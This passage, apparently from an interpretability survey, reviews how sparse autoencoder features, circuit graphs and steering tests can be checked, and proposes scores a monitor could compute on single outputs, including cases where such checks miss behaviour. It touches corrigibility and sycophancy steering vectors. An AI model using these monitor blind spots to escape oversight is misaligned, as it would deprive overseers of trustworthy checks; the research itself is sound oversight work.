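Removing error nodes shows how much a behaviour depends on them. Marks and colleagues developed a related method, sparse feature circuits, which uses SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLPs. It keeps the features and error nodes that matter most for a task and sets all others to their average values over the task's prompts. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C$ is

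$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

A research team applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with "go" rather than "goes". They defined $m$ as the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833.

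That mean was misleading because the formula divides by a number that can be close to zero. Suppose $m(\varnothing) = 0$. On a prompt where the full model barely prefers the right verb, with $m(M) = 0.1$, a circuit that scores 0.5 has a faithfulness of 5. On a prompt with $m(M) = 5$, the same circuit score gives a faithfulness of 0.1. The mean of the two is 2.55, even though the circuit fails on the only prompt where the model has a clear preference.

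The team therefore kept only the prompts with $m(M)$ above 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. Mean faithfulness fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so someone who relied on the average would have wrongly expected a mediocre explanation for every output.

The team then set the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their averages in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness dropped to 0.13. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs lowered faithfulness much less. The residual errors mattered most in layers 11 to 18, and removing those alone lowered faithfulness to about 0.3.

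One objection is that removing the errors may break the model simply because the later layers then receive activations unlike those they normally receive. This could happen even if the errors contained no information about the verb. The team replied that when they replaced an error node's value with the one from a matching sentence with the other grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb form. If the error merely kept activations realistic, swapping its value should not favour a particular verb form. The critic agreed that this made the objection much weaker, but thought that the errors might both carry information about the verb and keep activations realistic.

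The team found further support for its view by restoring the original values of the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 while keeping the error nodes removed. Faithfulness rose from 0.13 to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to matter largely because the model uses them to compute these later features. The errors might contain partial results spread over several layers, or ordinary features that the SAEs missed. Repeating the test separately for linear and nonlinear error could help distinguish these possibilities.

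### Attention patterns that the graph takes as given

Even a graph with no error nodes can omit the main step in the model's computation. Because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year in which World War II ended from three options labelled A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model determined that B was the right option, and neither score counts this gap as error.

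Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this a few months later. Before normalisation, the attention that one token pays to another depends on a product of their two activations. If we write each activation as a reconstruction plus an error, $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$, the score for a token $q$ attending to a token $k$ is

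$$\mathbf{x}_q^\top W \mathbf{x}_k = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_q^\top W \hat{\mathbf{x}}_k + \hat{\mathbf{x}}_q^\top W \mathbf{e}_k + \mathbf{e}_q^\top W \hat{\mathbf{x}}_k + \mathbf{e}_q^\top W \mathbf{e}_k$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix for each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer. The first term splits further into pairs of features, so researchers can list which pairs drew the model's attention. The other three terms contain the errors.

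In the World War II example, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features on the option "1945". When they suppressed those features there and added them to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. But they couldn't work out how the model had computed the "correct answer" features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues had to switch to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because the other dictionaries they tried accumulated errors across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. With these SAEs, effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt being studied.

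### Detecting mistakes from the graph

If correct and incorrect answers come from differently shaped graphs, a classifier could detect mistakes without knowing the right answer. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They trained per-layer transcoders for the model and built a graph for each step of its written reasoning. A classifier then used summary statistics of the graph to predict whether the step was wrong. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of simpler methods on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

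| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best score based on output probabilities | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |

The arithmetic result is impressive, but a threshold that caught 95% of mistakes would also flag 37% of correct steps. Because only 1.2% of steps were mistakes, that means about 32 false alarms for every mistake caught. The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.570 after training on arithmetic and 0.444, worse than guessing, after training on logic. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this, so the classifier needs labelled mistakes from the kind of task it will monitor. Zhao and colleagues think the method takes far too much computation for routine use.

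A graph built just before the model wrote a step also helped predict whether the step would contain a mistake, with AUROCs of 0.687, 0.860 and 0.703. In principle, a monitor could use such graphs to stop the model before it writes the mistake.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how a model answers questions from retrieved documents. They built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. The graphs of correct answers tended to have longer paths, more connections and influence spread over more tokens. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. This is a fairly weak comparison because only the classifier had learned from labelled examples.

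Neither study shows that the influence of error nodes predicts mistakes. Guo and colleagues' graph measures don't include it. Zhao and colleagues gave their classifier the total and average influence of error nodes, but tested these only together with other node statistics, such as the strengths of the active features. Removing the group lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.883, and any of the statistics could be responsible for the drop.

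One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows that a mistake can pass through an ordinary feature. Asked to evaluate $7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$, the model correctly computed $5 + 9 = 14$ but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph led to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147.

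## Steering one feature and comparing the response with the expected one

A circuit graph can reproduce an output exactly and still describe the wrong mechanism, so researchers check it by changing a feature and measuring how the rest of the model responds. They can test a feature the same way without a graph. If the feature does what its description implies, strengthening it should change the activations in later layers and the output in a predictable way.

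A steering test of feature $i$ has four steps:

1. Run the model as usual. Record the feature activations at later layers and the logits, which are the raw scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities.
2. Add a multiple $\alpha$ of the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the chosen layer.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the same quantities.
4. Compare the changes with the expected ones.

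Ablation is the special case of steering that removes a feature by setting $\alpha = -f_i$. The runs with and without steering must treat the SAE's reconstruction error the same way. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, leave the error out of both runs. If they had compared an ablated reconstruction with the original activation, the difference would have mixed the feature's effect with the error's. A monitor would do better to keep the error in both runs, because the unsteered run then gives the model's actual output.

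### Why the later layers matter

At the steered layer, the change in feature activations follows almost entirely from the SAE's weights. If $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the row of the encoder matrix for feature $j$, adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ changes that feature's raw score by $\alpha\,\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ on every input. In the three-number example, adding 2 along the second axis raises the second feature from 4 to 6, even though the output doesn't depend on that feature. A test that measured only the activations at this layer would therefore pass features that the model never uses.

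Ameisen and colleagues give a similar warning about graphs. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a token more likely. If attention patterns are frozen, suppressing A will almost certainly suppress B, because the same fixed weights determine both the edge from A to B and the measured effect. To test the graph, researchers need to check whether C and the token's probability also fall.

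Steering effects can remain orderly for many layers. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model at layer 16 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its SAE activations and those of a reference dataset. At layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, the divergence was a roughly parabolic function of steering strength, with its minimum at a similar strength in each layer. This divergence grows with the square of a small change, so we would expect a parabola if the feature activations changed roughly in proportion to steering strength. However, the divergence compares whole distributions and could hide individual features that responded unexpectedly.

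### The first-order prediction

Let $\phi_j(\mathbf{x})$ be the activation of a later feature $j$ as a function of the activation at the steered layer. The function includes all the model's layers in between and the later SAE's encoder. Where it is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\phi_j(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i) - \phi_j(\mathbf{x}) = \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\mathbf{d}_i^\top H_j\,\mathbf{d}_i + \cdots$$

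The gradient $\nabla\phi_j$ gives how fast feature $j$ changes with each coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$, and the matrix $H_j$ describes how the gradient changes. For a small push, the first term is a good approximation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses this term to explain why steering a feature disturbs others: a later feature changes if $\mathbf{d}_i$ overlaps with a direction it is sensitive to.

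Suppose a later feature computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_3 - 2)$. On the activation $(3, 4, 1)$ its value is 2, and it rises by 1 for each unit along the first axis. Adding 2 along that axis should raise it by 2, and it does. Subtracting 3 instead should lower it by 3, but it falls by only 2 because it cannot go below zero. A second feature computes $\max(0, x_1 - 4)$ and is off at this activation, so its gradient is zero and its expected response is zero. But adding 2 along the first axis raises it to 1.

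Neither gap means that the dictionary is missing a feature. The gradient passes through the entire model, including any directions that the SAE leaves out, so it can only be wrong because the response is nonlinear over the distance of the push. To test the features, we need a prediction that uses only the features, such as one calculated from the feature paths in a circuit graph. The total gap then has two parts:

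$$\text{observed} - \text{feature prediction} = (\text{observed} - \text{gradient prediction}) + (\text{gradient prediction} - \text{feature prediction})$$

Suppose steering a feature by $\alpha$ raises a token's logit by $0.5\alpha$ through later features and by $0.3\alpha$ through a direction that has no feature, and that nonlinearity adds another $0.1\alpha^2$.

| Push $\alpha$ | Observed change | Gradient prediction | Feature prediction | Total gap per unit of push |
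|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.31 |

As the push shrinks, the gap per unit of push approaches 0.3, which is the part due to the missing feature. Repeating a test with smaller pushes can therefore distinguish a gap caused by an incomplete description from one caused by too strong a push. The remaining gap may still have other causes, such as attention patterns that the graph holds fixed.

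### Gradients against correlations

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well gradients predict the change in the answer's log probability when a feature is changed. They used four model-SAE pairs from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely.

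They compared this with a regression of the output on the feature's activation across prompts, which predicted the correct direction in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than chance, probably in part because the regression used only the final token, so it predicted no change when a feature was active only on earlier tokens.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. FDFI, a method that scores features by importance while allowing for dependence between them, ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the first-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, though it changed the activation only about a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results.

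Guo, Li and Chen also prove that observing a model on ordinary text cannot, in general, establish what steering will do. In the three-number example, suppose the third coordinate is 1 on all observed text. A model that outputs $x_1 + x_3$ then gives the same outputs as one that outputs $x_1 + 1$, but a push along the third axis changes only the first model's output. The gradient does predict the effect of the push, because it is computed from the model's weights.

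A monitor could compute these gradients with one backward pass per output. They would show how strongly each feature affects that output, but not whether the features account for the output as a whole.

### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs' predictions against the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in every feature downstream. The size of the change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to the ablated feature over the downstream one. The graphs were therefore fairly good at identifying which effects would be large, but a Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so the predicted sizes could still have been wrong. The test also didn't measure whether an effect was positive or negative.

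They also tested how well each feature's influence in the graph predicted how much ablating the feature changed the output, measured by KL divergence. Influence through all paths predicted this better than the direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

A third test compared the local replacement model with the original. The two match exactly on the unperturbed prompt because the replacement model adds the errors back in as constants. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same push to both models at one token and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer after the push, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$, so the replacement model's response was roughly the right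 size but pointed about 37 degrees away from the original model's.

Over later layers, the predicted direction of the response became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the replacement model's frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. A tester therefore has to compromise on which layer to measure, because measuring at the steered layer reveals almost nothing, while many layers later the prediction may have failed for reasons unrelated to the feature.

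In individual cases, the graph can correctly show which path an intervention will disrupt but not exactly what the model will answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

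Some researchers often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original strength, instead of zero, to change an output noticeably. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. If setting a feature to zero has little effect, the feature may therefore be unimportant, or it may share its role with other features or with the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

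*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar ablation test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model, and reports agreement comparable to Anthropic's. It ablated features in the original model rather than in the local replacement model, because the graph is derived from the replacement model and would agree with it by definition.

A monitor could make these comparisons for a single output, but ablating every feature would take far too long, because each of the thousands active on a prompt would need an extra run. It could instead test only the few features that most influence the answer.

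### Input features and output features

Most feature labels come from the texts on which a feature is most active, so they describe when the feature is active. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) showed in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this can be a poor predictor of how the feature affects the model's output. They took 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the output. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in this list.

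The output score measures whether strengthening the feature actually promotes tokens on the list. Arad and colleagues ran the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and applied a strong push. If $r$ is the rank of the highest-ranked token from the list, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

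One feature at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It was active on the word "primary", but steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it by a suitable amount made the model write coherent text about hair.

Few features scored highly on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, while output scores were high in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but they may still affect the output by acting through later features. A score based on direct promotion of tokens would miss this effect.

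Choosing features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well steered text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, the mean score for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with earlier published scores of 0.191 and 0.140.

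A monitor could compute an output score for a single answer by replacing the neutral prompt with the real one, which would require an extra run for each feature. The score would show whether the feature can promote its tokens in that context. Because steering is much stronger than the feature's usual activation, the score wouldn't show that the feature had contributed to the answer. Ablating the feature at its actual strength would be a better test of its contribution.

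### Change in token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, select features by how much they change the model's confidence, without specifying which tokens should become more likely. They take the $k$ most probable tokens and average their negative log probabilities:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}})$$

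A lower $C_k$ means higher confidence. The best setting was $k = 1$, which uses only the most probable token. If steering lowers that token's probability from 0.6 to 0.4, $C_1$ rises by 0.41, from 0.51 to 0.92. Features that produce large changes in either direction are candidates for steering.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and rated steering using AxBench's method, on a scale from 0 to 2.

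| Selection method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The reported average improvement of 52.5% over the output score is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Comparing the two methods' scores directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. For each SAE, the results come from the group of features that steered best among several tried, so the criterion narrows the search but doesn't pick the features by itself.

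SAEs with more interpretable features were only slightly better for steering. Interpretability here means how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict where the feature will be active. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. After selection by token confidence, it fell to 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero. A description that accurately predicts when a feature is active is therefore weak evidence of what the feature does.

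The change in token confidence is easy to compute for a single output because it needs no list of expected tokens. But it would be a poor misfit score on its own. If steering changes the answer from "yes" with probability 0.6 to "no" with probability 0.6, $\Delta C_1$ is zero, although the KL divergence would detect the change.

### When the response reverses as the push grows

Testing a feature at only one strength can also be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Its label was "AI self-disclaimer", which implies that strengthening the feature should produce more disclaimers. They asked the model questions about its identity and collected 96 answers at each strength.

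| Push | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature *removed* the disclaimers. At +500, the model wrote in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought. Most of these answers soon became repetitive. Only 12 of 96 met a basic standard of varied, unrepeated wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual checks for broken text flagged none of the repetitive answers.

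A feature in Gemma 2 2B, also labelled as relating to disclaimers, provides cleaner evidence. Steering it by −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. The text remained as varied as before, but the share of answers in which the model wrote as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, which there was no reason to expect from the label.

These pushes were a quarter to a third of the average length of the model's activations, so a first-order prediction could easily fail. The results show that a label can be accurate near a feature's normal strength and wrong further away, but they do not show that a feature was missing. A search through the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent case, so such reversals may be uncommon.

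Effects may not add up across features either. A first-order prediction for three features is the sum of the three separate predictions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three philosophy-related features at −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three together kept the structure of the text but filled it with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activation about as far in random directions. Other sets of three features damaged the text in different ways but never produced the codes. A monitor that tested one feature at a time would have missed the combined effect.

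A monitor could repeat a steering test at several strengths for one output, but the number of extra runs would grow quickly. It would need only two or three extra runs to check whether the response is roughly proportional to steering strength over a narrow range.

### Stability and collateral spread

Duan tested whether steering a feature has the same effect in different contexts and how much else it changes. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) by adding the feature's direction, scaled by $\alpha = 1$, at the last token of various texts. In some of these texts the feature was barely active or off. Duan then measured the change in the logits and in a fixed set of later features.

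Let $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_c$ be the change in the logits in context $c$, and $\overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}$ its average over $n$ contexts. Signed stability is the average cosine similarity between the two:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \cos\!\left(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_c,\, \overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}}\right)$$

An absolute version ignores the sign of each cosine. If a feature has the same effect in two contexts and exactly the opposite effect in a third, its signed stability is $(1 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0.33$, but its absolute stability is 1.

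Collateral spread counts the later features that change by more than a threshold $\tau$, here 0.05, and divides by the average size of the effect on the output:

$$\text{Collateral per effect} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \#\{j : |\Delta u_{c,j}| > \tau\}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \lVert\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_c\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta u_{c,j}$ is the change in later feature $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Without the division, a feature could look clean just because it had almost no effect.

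Duan tried to predict both measures from properties of each feature, without steering. These properties included crowding, which is how closely the feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary, and the strength of the feature's direct effect on the logits. The table gives the strongest single predictor for each model.

| Model | Strongest predictor | What it predicted | Spearman correlation |
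|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | Later features changed | 0.466 |
| Pythia 70M | Direct effect on logits | Later features changed | 0.391 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Size of encoder weights | Signed stability | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on logits | Later features changed | 0.464 |

Combining the properties, except activation strength, gave useful predictions of the number of later features changed, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.63, but no single property worked best in every case. The benefits of choosing features by these predictions also varied by model. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia they were only more stable, and in Llama and Gemma they only had less collateral. A threshold fitted to one model may therefore not work on another.

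The weaker results for Gemma may be partly due to the size of the push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of 772 in a middle-to-late layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. The same push of 1 could be far smaller relative to Gemma's activations, which would make the effects harder to measure.

Absolute stability was only about 0.2 for the Llama features chosen in this way, so even features predicted to be clean had quite different effects in different contexts. Their descriptions may still be correct, because some features should have different effects in different contexts. A feature for copying the word that followed an earlier phrase, for example, should promote a different word whenever the text to be copied changes. Hoang and colleagues compared features for operations like this one with features for facts, such as which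 country a city is in. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of operation features were mostly scattered, while those of factual features more often fell into a few directions. Very few features of either kind had one consistent direction. A low stability score would therefore unfairly count against features that correctly represent an operation.

Both of Duan's measures score features, not individual outputs. Collateral spread is easy to adapt to a single output, since a monitor can count the later features that change in one context. Stability is an average over several contexts, but each term comes from just one. A monitor could therefore store a feature's average effect in advance and compute the cosine similarity between that average and the feature's effect on the current output. A low value would be a reason to look more closely if the feature had been stable elsewhere.

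### A response score for one output

A more direct misfit score would compare the observed responses with those predicted from the features alone. After the model answers, a monitor could pick the active features whose gradients have the largest effect on the answer. It would push each one slightly in both directions and take half the difference, which cancels the $\alpha^2$ term in the Taylor expansion. If $\Delta_i$ is the observed response of the later features and logits to feature $i$, and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the prediction, the score would be

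$$\text{Response misfit} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2}$$

The score is 0 if every prediction is right and 1 if the description predicts no response. The tester would first have to put feature activations and logits on a common scale, or the larger numbers would dominate the score. Testing ten features would take 20 extra runs of the layers after the steered one, plus the compute for the predictions. Anthropic's results suggest that even a good description would score around 0.4 one layer later, so a monitor would need a separate normal range for each layer. Because Ameisen and colleagues averaged over prompts, it is unclear how much the score would vary between ordinary outputs.

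This test can give a perfect score even when the output depends on a direction that no feature represents. In the three-number example, pushing along the first axis changes the output exactly as expected, and pushing along the second changes nothing, also as expected. The response misfit is therefore 0, but the features still miss a quarter of the output. Only a push along the third axis would reveal this, and the dictionary has no feature in that direction.

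## Steering a whole behaviour and checking whether the features register it

To steer a model along a direction that has no SAE feature, a tester can compute the direction from the model's own activations. If the model refuses one set of prompts and complies with a similar set, the average difference between the two sets of activations is a vector. Adding this vector to the activations often makes the model refuse other prompts too. Computing it doesn't require an SAE, so the dictionary may have no feature for it.

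We can test the features by steering the model with a vector for the behaviour and recording both the output and the feature activations. If the output changes but the changes in activations can't reproduce that effect, the behaviour depends on something the features don't express.

### The vector and an illustrative score

A common recipe for such vectors is contrastive activation addition. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, used it to study corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. One of their questions tells the model that it will be less helpful to users on free plans and asks whether it consents. They append the answer "(A)" to one copy of the question and "(B)" to another, then record the activation at the answer letter in each. If $\mathbf{x}_q^+$ is the activation for the answer that shows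 the behaviour and $\mathbf{x}_q^-$ the one for the answer that doesn't, the steering vector is the average over $N$ questions:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \left(\mathbf{x}_q^+ - \mathbf{x}_q^-\right)$$

Which letter shows the behaviour varies at random, so the effect of the letters themselves largely cancels.

To score the response, let $o(\cdot)$ be the output that the remaining layers compute from an activation. Steering changes $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$. The SAE encodes and decodes both, and the difference between the two reconstructions is the decoded feature change $\mathbf{r}$. The score is the share of the output change that remains unexplained when the tester applies only $\mathbf{r}$:

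$$U = \frac{\lVert o(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) - o(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}) \rVert}{\lVert o(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) - o(\mathbf{x}) \rVert}$$

This formula illustrates the idea and is not an established measure. In the three-number example, a push of 2 along the third axis raises the output by 2 without changing any feature activation, so $\mathbf{r}$ is zero and $U = 2/2 = 1$. The same push along the first axis gives $U = 0$, because the first feature reproduces the whole change. A push of 1 along each of these two axes gives $U = 0.5$. The score is undefined if steering leaves the output unchanged, as a push along the second axis does, and it exceeds 1 if the feature changes move the output in the direction opposite to the steering effect.

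Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use a measure similar to $U$ for a different purpose. They steer a model to refuse or comply, reset every connection outside a chosen circuit to its unsteered value, and calculate the share of the steering effect that remains. When the output is a single number, $U$ is one minus the equivalent share for the decoded feature changes instead of a circuit. Circuits with 8% to 11% of the connections recovered about 85% of the effect in three models, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. These circuits link attention heads and MLPs, so the result doesn't show whether SAE features carry the effect.

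Their method can also score an answer of many tokens. They feed the steered answer back to the model and, at each position, take the logit of the steered model's top token minus the logit of the unsteered model's top token. They skip positions where the two top tokens are the same, because steering has no effect to explain there.

### Why the SAE should not encode the steering vector itself

A shortcut would be to feed $\mathbf{v}$ to the SAE and see which features it activates. Mayne and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 14, and compared the result with that for a vector of zeros, which contains no behaviour. The table gives the activations of three of the features that the zero vector activates most strongly.

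| Feature | Zero vector | Corrigibility vector | Sycophancy vector | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.06 | 95.04 | 90.90 | 101.77 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.34 | 36.69 | 41.35 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 18.89 | 19.32 | 14.12 |

The same two features ranked highest for all seven behaviours tested. They ranked highest because of the encoder's bias, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$, a constant that the encoder adds whatever the input is. Steering vectors are much shorter than the model's activations, so the bias outweighs their effect on the features.

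Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Activations on ordinary text share a large constant component that lowers the raw score of feature 4888, and the encoder's bias offsets this, so the feature normally stays near zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the bias. The corrigibility vector contributes only about 6 to feature 4888, and the bias contributes the other 89. At ten times the length, the vector would contribute about 60, but the 89 from the bias would still have nothing to do with corrigibility.

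Feature activations also can't be negative, whereas a steering vector may work partly by suppressing features. Of the features active on positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. An SAE that encodes the vector directly gives such features an activation of zero. It may also activate an unrelated feature that points in nearly the opposite direction. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts, but the SAE activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt and has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004.

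A vector rebuilt this way can therefore fail to steer the model even if the dictionary has every feature the behaviour needs. A misfit score based on that vector would then be a false alarm.

### Encoding both activations and subtracting

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. The score $U$ does the same with the steered and unsteered activations. The SAE then receives complete activations, the bias cancels, and a feature's change can be negative.

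Encoding the actual activation also helps with an ambiguity they describe. If two features point in opposite directions, adding the same steering vector might strengthen one in some contexts and weaken the other in others. The vector alone can't show which will happen.

The cost is a second reconstruction error. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the error on the original activation and $\mathbf{e}_s$ the error on the steered one, then

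$$\mathbf{r} = \alpha\mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{e}_s - \mathbf{e}), \qquad \lVert \mathbf{e}_s - \mathbf{e} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{e}_s \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbf{e}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}$$

Suppose the push has length 30 and both errors have length 20. The difference between the errors has length 28, almost as much as the push itself, if they are at right angles, but only 9 if their cosine similarity is 0.9. The squared length of the difference is therefore twice that of either error only if the errors are at right angles. A small push should leave them similar, although a feature that switches on or off can change the error abruptly.

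An early test in *Activation Steering with SAEs* had mixed results. Conmy and Nanda built a steering vector for GPT-2 XL from the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They then rebuilt it by passing the activations for each sentence through an SAE and subtracting the reconstructions. For the same damage to the model's predictions, the rebuilt vector produced notably less text about weddings than the original at medium strengths, but slightly more at low and high ones. Using only the features that obviously fitted the concept did much worse. Including a few of the strongest features from the subtracted sentence improved that vector drastically, which supports the concern about negative contributions. Most of this SAE's features were never active, so newer SAEs may do better.

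Several later methods build steering vectors directly from feature differences. *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025) uses features that differ between contrasting prompts to steer Gemma 2 models. *SAE-SSV* (2025) starts from the difference between the average feature activations of positive and negative examples, then optimises it for the target behaviour and for fluent text. A baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* keeps only the largest positive and negative differences. These methods don't test whether the features carry everything an ordinary steering vector does.

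### Rebuilding task, refusal and sycophancy vectors

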